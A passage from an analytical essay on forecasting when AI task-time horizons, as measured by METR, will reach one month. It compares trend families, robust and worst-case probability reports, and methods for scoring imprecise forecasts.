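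An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is June 2025. METR put o3, released shortly before then, at about 110 minutes and GPT-5, released shortly after, at 137 minutes, so the ceiling must be around four hours. This particular S-curve has failed as a forecast, because within weeks of the paper METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lowest of Barry's corrected figures is above five hours.

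The paper's second model is more interesting. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a system to work through a problem in steps. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of k evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and finally levels off. In the middle phase, the growth rate of the logarithm is roughly

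k − x/α

at time x, where α is the spacing. Exponential growth then continues only while new technologies replace the maturing ones. The two-part forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattened afterward, and the horizons of about a work week reported in November are far above it. But the mechanism could still be right with a third technology, or with later inflection points. The evidence against one fitted ceiling is therefore a poor reason to remove every saturating curve from the set.

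### The record in late 2026

METR has had trouble measuring the latest systems. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating, and the new suite still had relatively few tasks that were hard for those systems. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The one-month threshold is about ten times that limit.

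According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer, but the systems did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The horizon of about a work week therefore describes checkable tasks on a new suite, and combining it with the older points in one trend requires assuming that both suites measure the same thing.

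Even at face value, the November figures aren't enough to identify the right family. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 720 hours in about February 2028. This is a month before Moss's interval for the linear family begins and well inside the intervals for the quadratic and the power law. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the date is May 2028, which is inside all three intervals.

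### A break in pretraining loss

The strongest recent sign of a change in trend comes from a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average logarithmic penalty per word or word fragment for those predictions, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code.

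Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

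Part of the break may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the results may not have been corrected for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into fragments, and notes that the held-out sample is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

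If the break is real, the forecast depends heavily on its cause. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That would be a single catch-up, after which loss should fall more slowly again. The other explanation is that AI systems now speed up AI research, in which case the rate at which loss falls could keep rising. A few models released over nine months aren't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

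There is some evidence for the second explanation at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capability there is advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

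The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes one of them in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's increase could be the same gain from training systems to reason, arriving a year later, even if AI did not accelerate the research.

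The size of a break in time horizons can't be inferred from the break in loss, whatever caused it. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to over two hours for GPT-5. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches systems to solve problems and write code. The two general capability indices also show no matching break in 2026, so a sevenfold change in one measure can evidently occur with almost no change in another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better results.

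### Building the set

One way to turn this evidence into an ambiguity set is to use a Wasserstein ball around past data. The theory used to set its radius assumes independent draws from the distribution being forecast, and past horizons are not. A forecaster could instead use deviations from the fitted trend. If the deviations of 15 frontier systems were independent, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, sampling error would put their observed distribution about 0.17 doublings from the true one, on average. But the trend itself may be wrong. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.6 months produces 1.1 more doublings than one of 4.3 months, and moving a whole distribution by 1.1 doublings moves it a Wasserstein distance of 1.1. The radius has to cover errors in the trend as well, and it has to grow with the length of the forecast. Sampling theory doesn't determine how fast it should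 grow, so the forecaster has to choose.

A moment set is worse in this respect, because defining it requires the mean of the future distribution, which is most of what the forecaster wants to know. The bounds also quickly become useless, as in the invented example with a threshold two doublings away. With a mean gain of 2.5 doublings and a variance of 0.5, the crossing probability can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If the mean can be anywhere from 1.75 to 3, the range covered by the three trend families, the crossing probability can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The three families gave 36% to 92%, so all the additional width comes from strange distributions that nobody proposed.

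Readers can see what is on a finite list. They can delete the saturating curve, or add another, and see what changes. But the list gives no protection against possibilities that aren't on it. Moss's list, for example, has no trend with a sudden change of slope. Moss would have tried one with a break around the release of o1, in late 2024, if METR's public repository had contained all the older data.

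Robust Bayesian statistics has a simple partial remedy, called contamination. The forecaster reserves a share η of the probability for something not on the list and lets it behave in any way at all. If p_L and p_U are the smallest and largest crossing probabilities on the list, the new range is

(1 − η) · p_L to (1 − η) · p_U + η

With η = 10%, the range for the three families widens from 36–92% to 32–93%. The share is a judgement, but readers can understand and dispute it, unlike a radius of 0.2 doublings. Its limitation is that 10% is far too small if the whole list is wrong.

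The last kind of set allows a break of a stated size. Suppose horizons now grow by b doublings a month, and at some point s months from now the rate is multiplied by r. After τ months the gain is

b · (s + r · (τ − s))

If r can take any value from 1/R to R, the largest and smallest gains both occur when the break is immediate (s = 0). In the invented example, b is 0.25 doublings a month, τ is ten months, the threshold is two doublings away and the standard deviation is 0.71.

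| Largest change in growth rate, R | Smallest crossing probability | Largest crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 76% | 76% |
| 1.3 times | 46% | 96% |
| 2 times | 14% | over 99% |
| 3 times | 5% | over 99% |
| 7 times | 1% | over 99% |

The evidence can suggest values for R. The doublings of pace on the Epoch index support R = 2, and METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also described a change close to a factor of two in time horizons, from a doubling time of seven months to about 3.5 months. The loss data give R = 7, but using that value for time horizons would require a conversion between loss and time horizons that doesn't exist.

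All of these breaks are accelerations. If the forecaster allows only accelerations, the smallest probability stays at 76%, but allowing an equal slowdown lowers it to 14% when R is 2. There are reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return toward seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing costs and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November counts against a return in 2026 but leaves 2027 open. I would be wrong to exclude a slowdown on so little evidence.

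The timing of a break matters nearly as much as its size. If the growth rate halves five months into the ten-month period, the crossing probability falls only to 43%.

### Can past forecasts set the size?

Newer methods try to replace these judgements with calibration. In the conformal version, the forecaster goes back over n past cases and finds, for each, the smallest set that would have contained the truth. Using the largest of those n sizes for the next case then gives coverage of at least

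n / (n + 1)

provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases was equally likely. No assumption about the shape of the distribution is necessary, which makes the method attractive for a quantity as poorly understood as AI capability.

The difficulty is having enough cases, since a 95% guarantee needs 19. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, so it contains at most three separate two-year periods, enough for a 75% guarantee, or nine separate ten-month periods, enough for 90%. Overlapping periods would raise the count but share most of their data. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because the pace changed after the years of seven-month doublings that produced the earlier errors.

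Some conformal methods avoid assuming exchangeability by widening the set after each miss and narrowing it after each success. They control the share of misses over a long run of forecasts, such as daily predictions of electricity demand, but give no assurance about a single forecast for a date in 2028. Methods that learn the shape of the set similarly need many solved examples of the same kind of problem.

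Other benchmarks could supply more cases, but their trends don't break independently. Epoch AI found that several of its metrics accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, though an index built from WeirdML V2, which allows a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A forecaster who had calibrated on all of those metrics before 2024 would have had several series but something closer to one event from which to learn how large a break can be.

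## What do the two reports say about the same threshold, and what does each leave out?

Moss's four trend families make a convenient ambiguity set. They fit METR's record about equally well, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a crossing date with a 95% interval for every family except the saturating one. Those dates are enough to calculate both kinds of report on whether the longest 50% horizon passes one month by 30 June 2028.

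### From crossing dates to probabilities

The 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide. If a family's crossing date is roughly normal, then

P(crossing by date D) = Φ((D − mean date) / (interval width / 3.92))

For the exponential family, the mean crossing date is September 2028, and the interval runs from March 2028 to May 2029. This 14-month interval implies a standard deviation of 3.6 months. 30 June 2028 is 2.5 months, or 0.70 standard deviations, before mid-September, so the probability of crossing the threshold by then is 24%. The same calculation gives 94% for the quadratic family and 86% for the power law. The saturating family almost never reaches the one-month threshold, so its probability is close to zero.

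These numbers are an illustration, not a current forecast. The newest system in Moss's data was GPT-5.2. Faisal reports a work-week horizon from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. At recent doubling times, that horizon would reach Moss's one-month threshold between February and May 2028, so an exponential trend fitted today would probably put the probability of crossing it above one half.

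The normal approximation is crude but introduces little error. Moss's intervals are longer on the late side than on the early side, and fitting each side separately gives 21%, 91% and 82%. The intervals are also too narrow. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in human task times widens the intervals around horizons by 14%. If the intervals around crossing dates also widened by 14%, the three probabilities would be 27%, 91% and 83%.

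The length of a month matters far more. If a month is METR's 167 working hours instead of Moss's 720 hours, the exponential family's probability of crossing the threshold by 30 June 2028 is about 97%. The probabilities from the other two growing families could only rise, so all three would nearly agree, and only the saturating family's would clearly differ.

### Adding a ceiling

The saturating family is the most plausible one for a forecaster to leave out, so the table gives each report with and without it.

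| Report on a one-month horizon by 30 June 2028 | Three growing families | Saturating family added |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest probability | 24% and 94% | 0% and 94% |
| Minimax loss, either rule | 50% | 50% |
| Minimax regret, quadratic rule | 59% | 47% |
| Minimax regret, logarithmic rule | 61% | 44% |
| Equal-weight average | 68% | 51% |

The largest probability is 94% in both columns because it comes from the quadratic family each time. A planner who fears an early crossing therefore gets the same worst-case report whether or not AI might be about to hit a ceiling. For an investor who fears a late crossing, allowing for that ceiling lowers the worst-case probability from 24% to 0%.

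The minimax-loss forecast doesn't move either, because the range already contained one half.

Under minimax regret, the quadratic rule's forecast is the midpoint of the range, so adding the saturating family lowers it by half as much as it lowers the bottom of the range. The logarithmic rule's forecast falls further, from just above the old midpoint to just below the new one, because it lies nearer to whichever end of the range is closer to certainty. That is the upper end, 94%, until the saturating family brings the lower end down to 0%. This 0% treats "almost never" as never. If the saturating family had a 2% chance of reaching a month, the logarithmic forecast would be 2.5 points higher.

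The average drops by a quarter because a quarter of the weight is now on a family that gives zero. The new average, 51%, is close to the minimax-loss forecast of 50% only by coincidence. If the power law had given 30% instead of 86%, the averages would be 49% without the saturating family and 37% with it, and every other number in the table would be the same.

A worst-case report also uses only the lowest and highest values in the set. In that example, a reader who sees only "24% to 94%" can't tell that two of the three growing families are above 85%. The range would be the same if the set had ten more families that all gave 90%, or ten more that all gave 30%.

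The range also does not reflect how well the evidence supports each family. Even if the gap between Moss's best and worst scores were taken at face value, as odds of about 400 to 1, the range would still include both families in full. The forecaster's choice of which families to include is the only judgement about evidence that affects the result.

### Two worst cases at once

The worst-case probability for one event is a probability that some family gives. When a report covers two events, there may be no single family that gives both worst-case probabilities. Suppose the second event is that the longest horizon is still below 125 years at the end of 2031. Moss uses 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's automated coder, and also gives dates for crossing it. The probabilities below come from the same approximation, except for the quadratic family's 3%, which comes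 from its interval, where 2.5% of the probability falls after March 2032.

| Trend family | One month by 30 June 2028 | Still below 125 years at the end of 2031 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 24% | 82% | 106% |
| Quadratic | 94% | 3% | 97% |
| Power law | 86% | 7% | 93% |
| Saturating | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest in each column | 94% | 100% | 106% |

Suppose a government will have to spend heavily if AI systems can do month-long projects by mid-2028, and has also promised voters tax revenue that depends on AI reaching 125-year horizons by 2032. It fears that AI will reach the first threshold and that it will miss the second. Separate worst-case reports would put the probabilities of these outcomes at 94% and 100%. If both probabilities came from the same distribution, there would be a 94% chance that horizons reach a month by mid-2028 and then fail to reach 125 years in the next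 three and a half years.

No family in the set predicts anything like this. The probability of both events can't exceed the probability of either one, so it is at most 24% for the exponential family, 7% for the power law and 3% for the quadratic. Even 24% is too high for the exponential family, because uncertainty about the doubling time moves both dates together. If they moved exactly together, the 18% of futures that reach 125 years by the end of 2031 would all be among the 24% that reach a month by mid-2028, and both events would happen only in the remaining 6%.

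The sums in the table matter for the government's budget. If each event costs the government one unit, adding the separate worst cases gives an expected cost of 1.94, but the largest expected cost under any single family is 1.06. That maximum comes from the exponential family, which isn't the worst family for either event by itself. A forecaster who had published the two worst cases and discarded the families could not work this out.

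A fast start followed by a slowdown isn't absurd, though, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted one. If horizons reached one month in June 2028 and then doubled every seven months, they would reach 125 years after about ten and a half doublings, in the second half of 2034, and both events would happen. A forecaster who thinks this plausible should add it to the set as a fifth family, with a probability for each event. The report would then include the combination because somebody had argued for it, rather than because two maxima were printed side by side.

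### Fifty per cent from ignorance

A single robust probability doesn't show how wide the set of probabilities is. The minimax-loss forecast is 50% for a range of 24% to 94%, but it is also 50% for 49% to 51%, for 0% to 100%, and for a fair coin.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this difference famous in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described choices that many reasonable people make and that no set of probabilities can explain. (Savage's axioms are conditions under which a person's choices look as if they maximise expected utility under a single probability distribution.) In the simplest version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture. They can't be choosing it because they think their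 colour is more likely there, as the economics teaching site Econport points out, since they choose the same urn when they bet on the other colour.

A second version has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". With a single distribution, the first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite. The ambiguity set explains both choices:

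| Bet | Smallest chance of winning | Largest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Anyone who compares bets by their smallest chance of winning will choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and described it with a simple decision rule. But a forecaster who minimises regret under the quadratic rule would report the midpoint for black, which is 1/3, and would also report 1/3 for red. These identical reports leave out the difference between the two colours that people care about.

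People have long disagreed about whether the width of the range *should* matter. A strict Bayesian would say that only the probability matters for a single bet, whatever it rests on. But even the Bayesian can use the width if there is a chance to learn something before betting. More study of a fair coin will leave its probability of heads at 50%. A forecast of 50% made from Moss's four families could become 0%, 24%, 86% or 94% if the forecaster found out which family was right. It may therefore be worth paying for better measurements or waiting a few months for them.

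It is cheap to restore the width under the quadratic rule. The worst regret of the midpoint forecast is the square of half the width, so a forecaster can print it next to the forecast:

smallest and largest probability = forecast ± √(worst regret)

A forecast of 59% with a worst regret of 0.12 can only have come from a range of about 24% to 94%. A forecast of 47% with a worst regret of 0.22 came from a range of 0% to 94%. Readers can't work out the range from the minimax-loss forecast of 50%, because its worst expected loss is 0.25 for every range that contains 50%.

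Even with the width restored, the reader doesn't know which families disagree or what evidence would settle their disagreements. Some are much easier to settle than others. With equal starting weights, Bayes' rule gives the following weights after 30 June 2028.

| Trend family | Weight if the horizon has passed a month | Weight if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 46% | 3% |
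| Power law | 42% | 7% |
| Saturating | 0% | 51% |

A crossing would rule out the saturating family and be strong evidence against the exponential one, but it would barely help distinguish the quadratic from the power law. If there were no crossing, the remaining question would be whether growth was exponential or had stopped. The older measurements couldn't help with any of this because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

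Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a published example of one distribution that blends two trends, the long-run one and a possibly faster recent one. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. If horizons had been doubling every four months, January's five hours would have become 40 by December, so the centre of a fast trend was already at the forecast's 80th percentile. The next system, Claude Opus 4.6, then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra's post explained the reasoning behind the forecast, and a reader who knew that it blended two trends could have moved some weight to the faster one, though not much with so wide an interval. With only the three percentiles, a reader could see that 12 hours was high for so early in the year, but not what to conclude from it.

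### A curve made of robust probabilities

A forecaster might try to recover some detail by publishing a minimax-loss forecast for every date, not only for 30 June 2028. With the three growing families, that forecast rises until mid-November 2027, then, strangely, stays at exactly 50% for ten months. During the first rise it equals the quadratic family's probability, which is the largest of the three and still below one half. It starts to rise again in mid-September 2028, when the exponential family's probability, the smallest of the three, reaches one half.

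Someone who read this curve as a distribution of crossing dates would conclude that a crossing between November 2027 and September 2028 was impossible, although its probability under the power law is 59%. When the set includes the saturating family, the curve stays at 50% forever, and the same reader would conclude that there is an even chance that no AI system will ever reach the one-month threshold.

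Each point on the curve is the correct worst case for its own date. Together, the points don't form a sensible distribution of dates, because a different family can be the worst one at each date, just as different families were worst for the government's two events. To get a sensible distribution, the forecaster has to choose it as a whole, using a score that covers all the dates. The minimax-regret mixture is chosen this way, and because it is an average of the families, it puts probability wherever a family with positive weight does.

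### Why is each family in the set?

Neither report contains the forecaster's reasons for including each family, and in this example some reasons are much stronger than others. The exponential has fit METR's data well for years. Moss calls the quadratic the simplest faster-than-exponential function but admits the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and included the saturating family "because, well, why not?" The power law is the simplest function that can bend either way.

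That is a good enough reason to try fitting the curve, but a weak one for letting it lower a forecast by 12 to 17 points, as it does to both regret forecasts and the average in the first table. A reader who knew the reason might give the saturating family a weight of 5% and divide the rest equally, which results in 65% instead of 51%. Another reader might know a better argument for a ceiling, such as a shortage of computing power or data, and give that family far more weight, but neither reader could make the correction from the number alone.

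Both reports also assume a definition of the event, and changing the success rate can matter as much as changing the family. If the AI system must have an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, Moss's dates give the three growing families probabilities of about 3%, 80% and 67%. If it must have an 80% chance on a randomly chosen month-long task, all three give about 21% or less. METR staff think Moss's figures for random tasks are too low, but even if everyone agreed on the figures, they would still have to choose between these definitions.

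The measured horizon also depends on which tasks count. Faisal describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% success horizon on employees' real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. An ambiguity set of trend families can't cover a gap like this, because every family in it forecasts the same measure.

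### Publishing the set

The obvious remedy is to publish each family with its probability for the event and the reason for including it. Readers can calculate every summary report from the four probabilities, which they can't recover from a summary. Moss imagines a reader who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and has no preference between the quadratic and the power law. This reader can average the two families' probabilities, 94% and 86%, to get 90%. Someone who agrees with the commenter who favoured the exponential and a slightly faster power law can drop the other two families and get a first approximation of 24% to 86%, although the power law would need refitting to the longer record.

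Separate probabilities for two events don't determine the probability that both happen. The 6% chance that an exponential trend produces both of the government's feared events relies on a guess about how closely the two dates move together. A forecaster can remove the guesswork by releasing a few thousand simulated trajectories from each family, so that readers can count how many contain a given combination of events, including combinations the forecaster never considered. This takes little extra work for anyone who fits models as Moss does, because the fitting already produces the draws. METR does something similar for its measurements by publishing its code and much of its data, which made both Moss's and ErnestScribbler's analyses possible.

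The drawback is that the full set is long and grows quickly. Four families, two lengths of month, three definitions of success, and a choice between no break, a speed-up and a slowdown make 72 probabilities for one deadline. Few readers will look at 72 numbers, and those who do may pick the one they like. An advocate for urgent regulation can accurately quote the 94%, and an opponent the 0%, from the same table. Giving the families equal rows also suggests that they have equal support, which is wrong if one has years of data behind it and another was included out of curiosity.

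A forecaster can't list every distribution in a Wasserstein ball or a moment set, because there are infinitely many. The forecaster can publish only the rule that defines the set, which is a nominal distribution and a radius for the ball, or a mean and a variance for the moment set. This rule is short and complete, but readers would have to solve an optimisation problem to learn anything about their own event. In practice, they would depend on whichever worst cases the forecaster had chosen to compute.

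Moss's list is short, so the four families, their probabilities for the month and a sentence justifying each would take up about as much space as the table of five summary reports. A forecaster who wants a headline number can put one above the list, with the name of the criterion that produced it.

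## Can either report be scored against what happens?

A robust distribution becomes an ordinary forecast once someone publishes it, and a proper scoring rule can grade it without using the set it was derived from. Moss's three growing trend families gave a minimax-regret forecast of 59% that the longest 50% horizon passes one month by 30 June 2028. Under the quadratic rule, its penalty will be 0.17 if the horizon passes and 0.35 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of whether 59% was a good forecast, but anyone can add up the penalties over many questions and compare the total with another forecaster's.

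The worst-case report from the same families gives a probability of at most 94%, which is compatible with either outcome. To reject that bound at the usual 5% significance level, a critic would need 49 independent events with the same bound, all of which happened. If each question covered a separate ten-month period, this would take 41 years. Events that don't happen never count against an upper bound.

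Lower bounds on the probability have the opposite problem. Tighter bounds are easier to test. For example, if the forecaster says "at most 15%" about each of ten independent events, four occurrences are enough to reject the claim at the 5% level.

### An interval that is never wrong

A forecaster who reports both ends of the range can be wrong in either direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a test for a series of such intervals. They are "imprecisely calibrated" if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For example, ten intervals of 24% to 94% pass if between three and nine of the events happen.

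A forecaster who always reports 0 to 100% passes this test every time but tells the reader nothing. With only one event, the count is either 0 or 1, so an interval of 24% to 94% fails whatever happens, and only 0 to 100% is certain to pass.

Simple penalties that take width into account don't solve this problem. If we apply the quadratic penalty to whichever end of the interval is nearer to the outcome, widening the interval never worsens the score, and a forecaster who says 0 to 100% always gets a perfect one. If we use the farther end instead, widening never improves the score, so someone whose actual interval is 24% to 94% will do better, whatever happens, by reporting just 59%.

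### Why no score works for every set

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, slightly generalise a theorem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012, which implies that no cleverer penalty avoids this problem. The theorem concerns a score with these properties:

- It is a single real number.
- It depends only on the report and the outcome.
- A small change in the report changes it only slightly.
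- No honest report does worse than some other report whatever happens.
- Forecasters expect to do strictly best by reporting the interval they believe.

The conflict can be shown for one yes-or-no event, where the rule gives each interval two penalties, one for each outcome. If no interval is worse than another whatever happens, a lower penalty for a crossing must always come with a higher penalty for no crossing. The first penalty therefore determines the second, so a single number describes the pair. But an interval has two ends that can vary separately, and any continuous function that turns two such numbers into one sometimes gives the same result for different inputs. At least two different intervals must therefore have the same penalties under both outcomes, and a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to report it rather than the other.

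Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a harsher result under a stronger requirement, that the honest report must do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster honestly reports 0 to 100%, their set includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so that report must have the lowest possible penalty under both outcomes. A forecaster who believes 60% must do at least as well by reporting 60% as by reporting 0 to 100%, which is possible only if the two reports have the same penalties. The same reasoning applies to every report except complete certainty, so the rule gives all of these reports the same score.

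Any solution has to give up one of the properties. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop the word "strictly" from the last property, so that honesty never scores worse than lying but sometimes scores the same. The philosopher Jim Joyce would rather drop the requirement that the score be a single number. For a reader of AI forecasts, Joyce's option could mean keeping one record of how often the intervals pass the calibration test and another of how wide they are. These records are informative, but they don't rank a forecaster with narrow intervals that sometimes fail against one with wide intervals that always pass.

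### Scoring the decision that a set leads to

A score can also depend on what the reader does with the report. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) assume that the reader takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the reported set. The forecaster's penalty is the loss from that action.

In the invented example, where only the mean and variance of the log horizon are known, the probability of passing 167 hours is between 0 and 15%. Suppose a reader loses 1 unit by preparing and 6 by being unprepared when the horizon passes 167 hours. A reader given the true range waits, because the worst expected loss from waiting is 0.15 × 6 = 0.90. A reader told "0 to 100%" prepares and loses 1. The vague report leads to a worse decision, so the forecaster gets a worse score.

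The two reports score differently only when vagueness changes the reader's decision. If the loss from an unprepared crossing is 10, both reports lead the reader to prepare, so their scores are identical. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the true set never scores worse than another report, but that for any loss function it sometimes ties with a single distribution, usually Grünwald and Dawid's maximum-entropy distribution. They also prove that every wrong set scores worse than the true one under some loss function. A set is therefore worth reporting mainly when the forecaster doesn't know what losses the readers face.

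Their definition of calibration treats the forecaster as an insurer who sells the reader cover against the loss from following the forecast. The premium equals the largest expected loss under any distribution in the reported set. A calibrated forecaster breaks even in the long run when outcomes come from the worst distribution in the true set.

| Report on passing 167 hours | Reader's action | Premium | Largest average claim |
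|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (robust distribution) | wait | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0 to 15% | wait | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 to 100% | prepare | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The premium based on the robust distribution is far too low here because the distribution was chosen for its score over all horizons, not for this decision. Fröhlich and Williamson show that this mismatch can occur even when the forecaster uses the right loss function, so the forecast with the best worst-case score can still understate losses. A premium based on a set wider than the true one is always high enough. A forecaster who reports 0 to 100% is therefore safe from bankruptcy, but reporting the true set gives the lowest premium of any calibrated report based on the same information.

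They tested both goals on census data, predicting whether a person has a job and treating each of the 50 US states as a separate distribution. One kind of model gave each person a single probability, chosen to minimize the average loss in the worst state. Another gave each person a set of probabilities, one from a separate model for each state. For four different weightings of the two kinds of error, the single forecasts designed for that weighting had a worst-state loss 5 to 17% below the set's on new data. But the losses estimated from single forecasts could be far too low, while those estimated from the sets were high enough in almost every case.

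I doubt that this kind of evaluation can work for trend families. The smallest state in the census data, Wyoming, had 4,552 records, so Fröhlich and Williamson could measure the average loss there as well as in California. Someone forecasting AI will see only one history, so if growth turns out to be exponential, nobody can measure the loss a forecast would have had under a saturating curve. Fröhlich and Williamson also treat the differences between distributions as real features of the world. They leave open how to add ignorance about which distribution is true, but that ignorance is the only reason to have several trend families.

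### Paying for an honest interval

Singh and colleagues let the score depend on the reader in another way. The reader first tells the forecaster how they might reduce an interval to one probability, but makes the final choice at random after receiving the report. In a version with the quadratic penalty, the reader draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and scores the forecast

(1 − λ) · lower end + λ · upper end

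If the forecaster weighs the ends of their own interval by the same λ, reporting their true interval is strictly best, because any other interval gives the wrong forecast for some draws of λ. Vagueness is also penalized, since a report of 0 to 100% has an average penalty of 0.33 whatever happens, compared with 0.25 for a report of 50%.

That condition may well not hold. Suppose a forecaster's range is 24% to 94%, but they would bet at the midpoint whatever number the reader drew. By their own estimate, reporting the full range has an expected penalty of 0.28, while reporting 59% has one of 0.24. They will therefore report 59%, and the reader won't learn that there was a range. The method gets sets from forecasters who adopt the reader's way of resolving their uncertainty, but single numbers from those who have settled on their own.

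In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, who include all three people who proved the 2012 theorem, keep the ordinary scoring rules but ask which single forecasts the forecaster would consider acceptable under a proper rule. The answer depends on what "acceptable" means. Moss's four families gave 0%, 24%, 86% and 94% for the month-long horizon. If a forecast is acceptable whenever it is best under at least one family, only those four forecasts qualify. If it is acceptable whenever no other forecast is better under all four, every forecast from 0% to 94% qualifies. A minimax-loss forecaster accepts only 50%.

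That last answer also changes with the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues construct a proper rule under which the minimax-loss forecast for the same set is 58%. The first two answers are the same for every strictly proper rule, so they give information about the forecaster's beliefs that the robust forecast leaves out. But they rely on the forecaster's honesty, because there is no penalty for falsely calling every number acceptable.

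### Two milestones, one trend

Scoring works best with many independent results, and AI milestones are far from independent. If ten independent events each have a 50% probability, the chance that all ten happen is 1 in 1,024. If all ten depend on whether one trend continues, that chance could be 1 in 2, and a forecaster who gets them all right has in effect made one successful forecast.

Moss's families show how strong the dependence can be. With equal weights, they give a 51% probability of a one-month horizon by mid-2028 and a 52% probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2031. The chance of both would be 27% if the two events were independent, but it is between 44% and 50%, depending on how closely the two dates move together within each family. If AI systems reach a one-month horizon by mid-2028, the second milestone has a probability of at least 86%, so its result three and a half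 years later adds very little.

This happens even if every family treats the two events as independent. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which two experts agree that events A and B are unrelated. One gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives 60% and 80%. The average forecast for A is 50%, but it rises to 56% if B happens, because B is evidence that the second expert is right. Uncertainty about the model links the results in the same way, so a forecast can be tested much less than the number of milestones suggests.

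### A forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good practical test because it has a deadline and a published review. The forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In the review, on 5 March, Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for such a large revision because its interval was wide. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With ten months of fast progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

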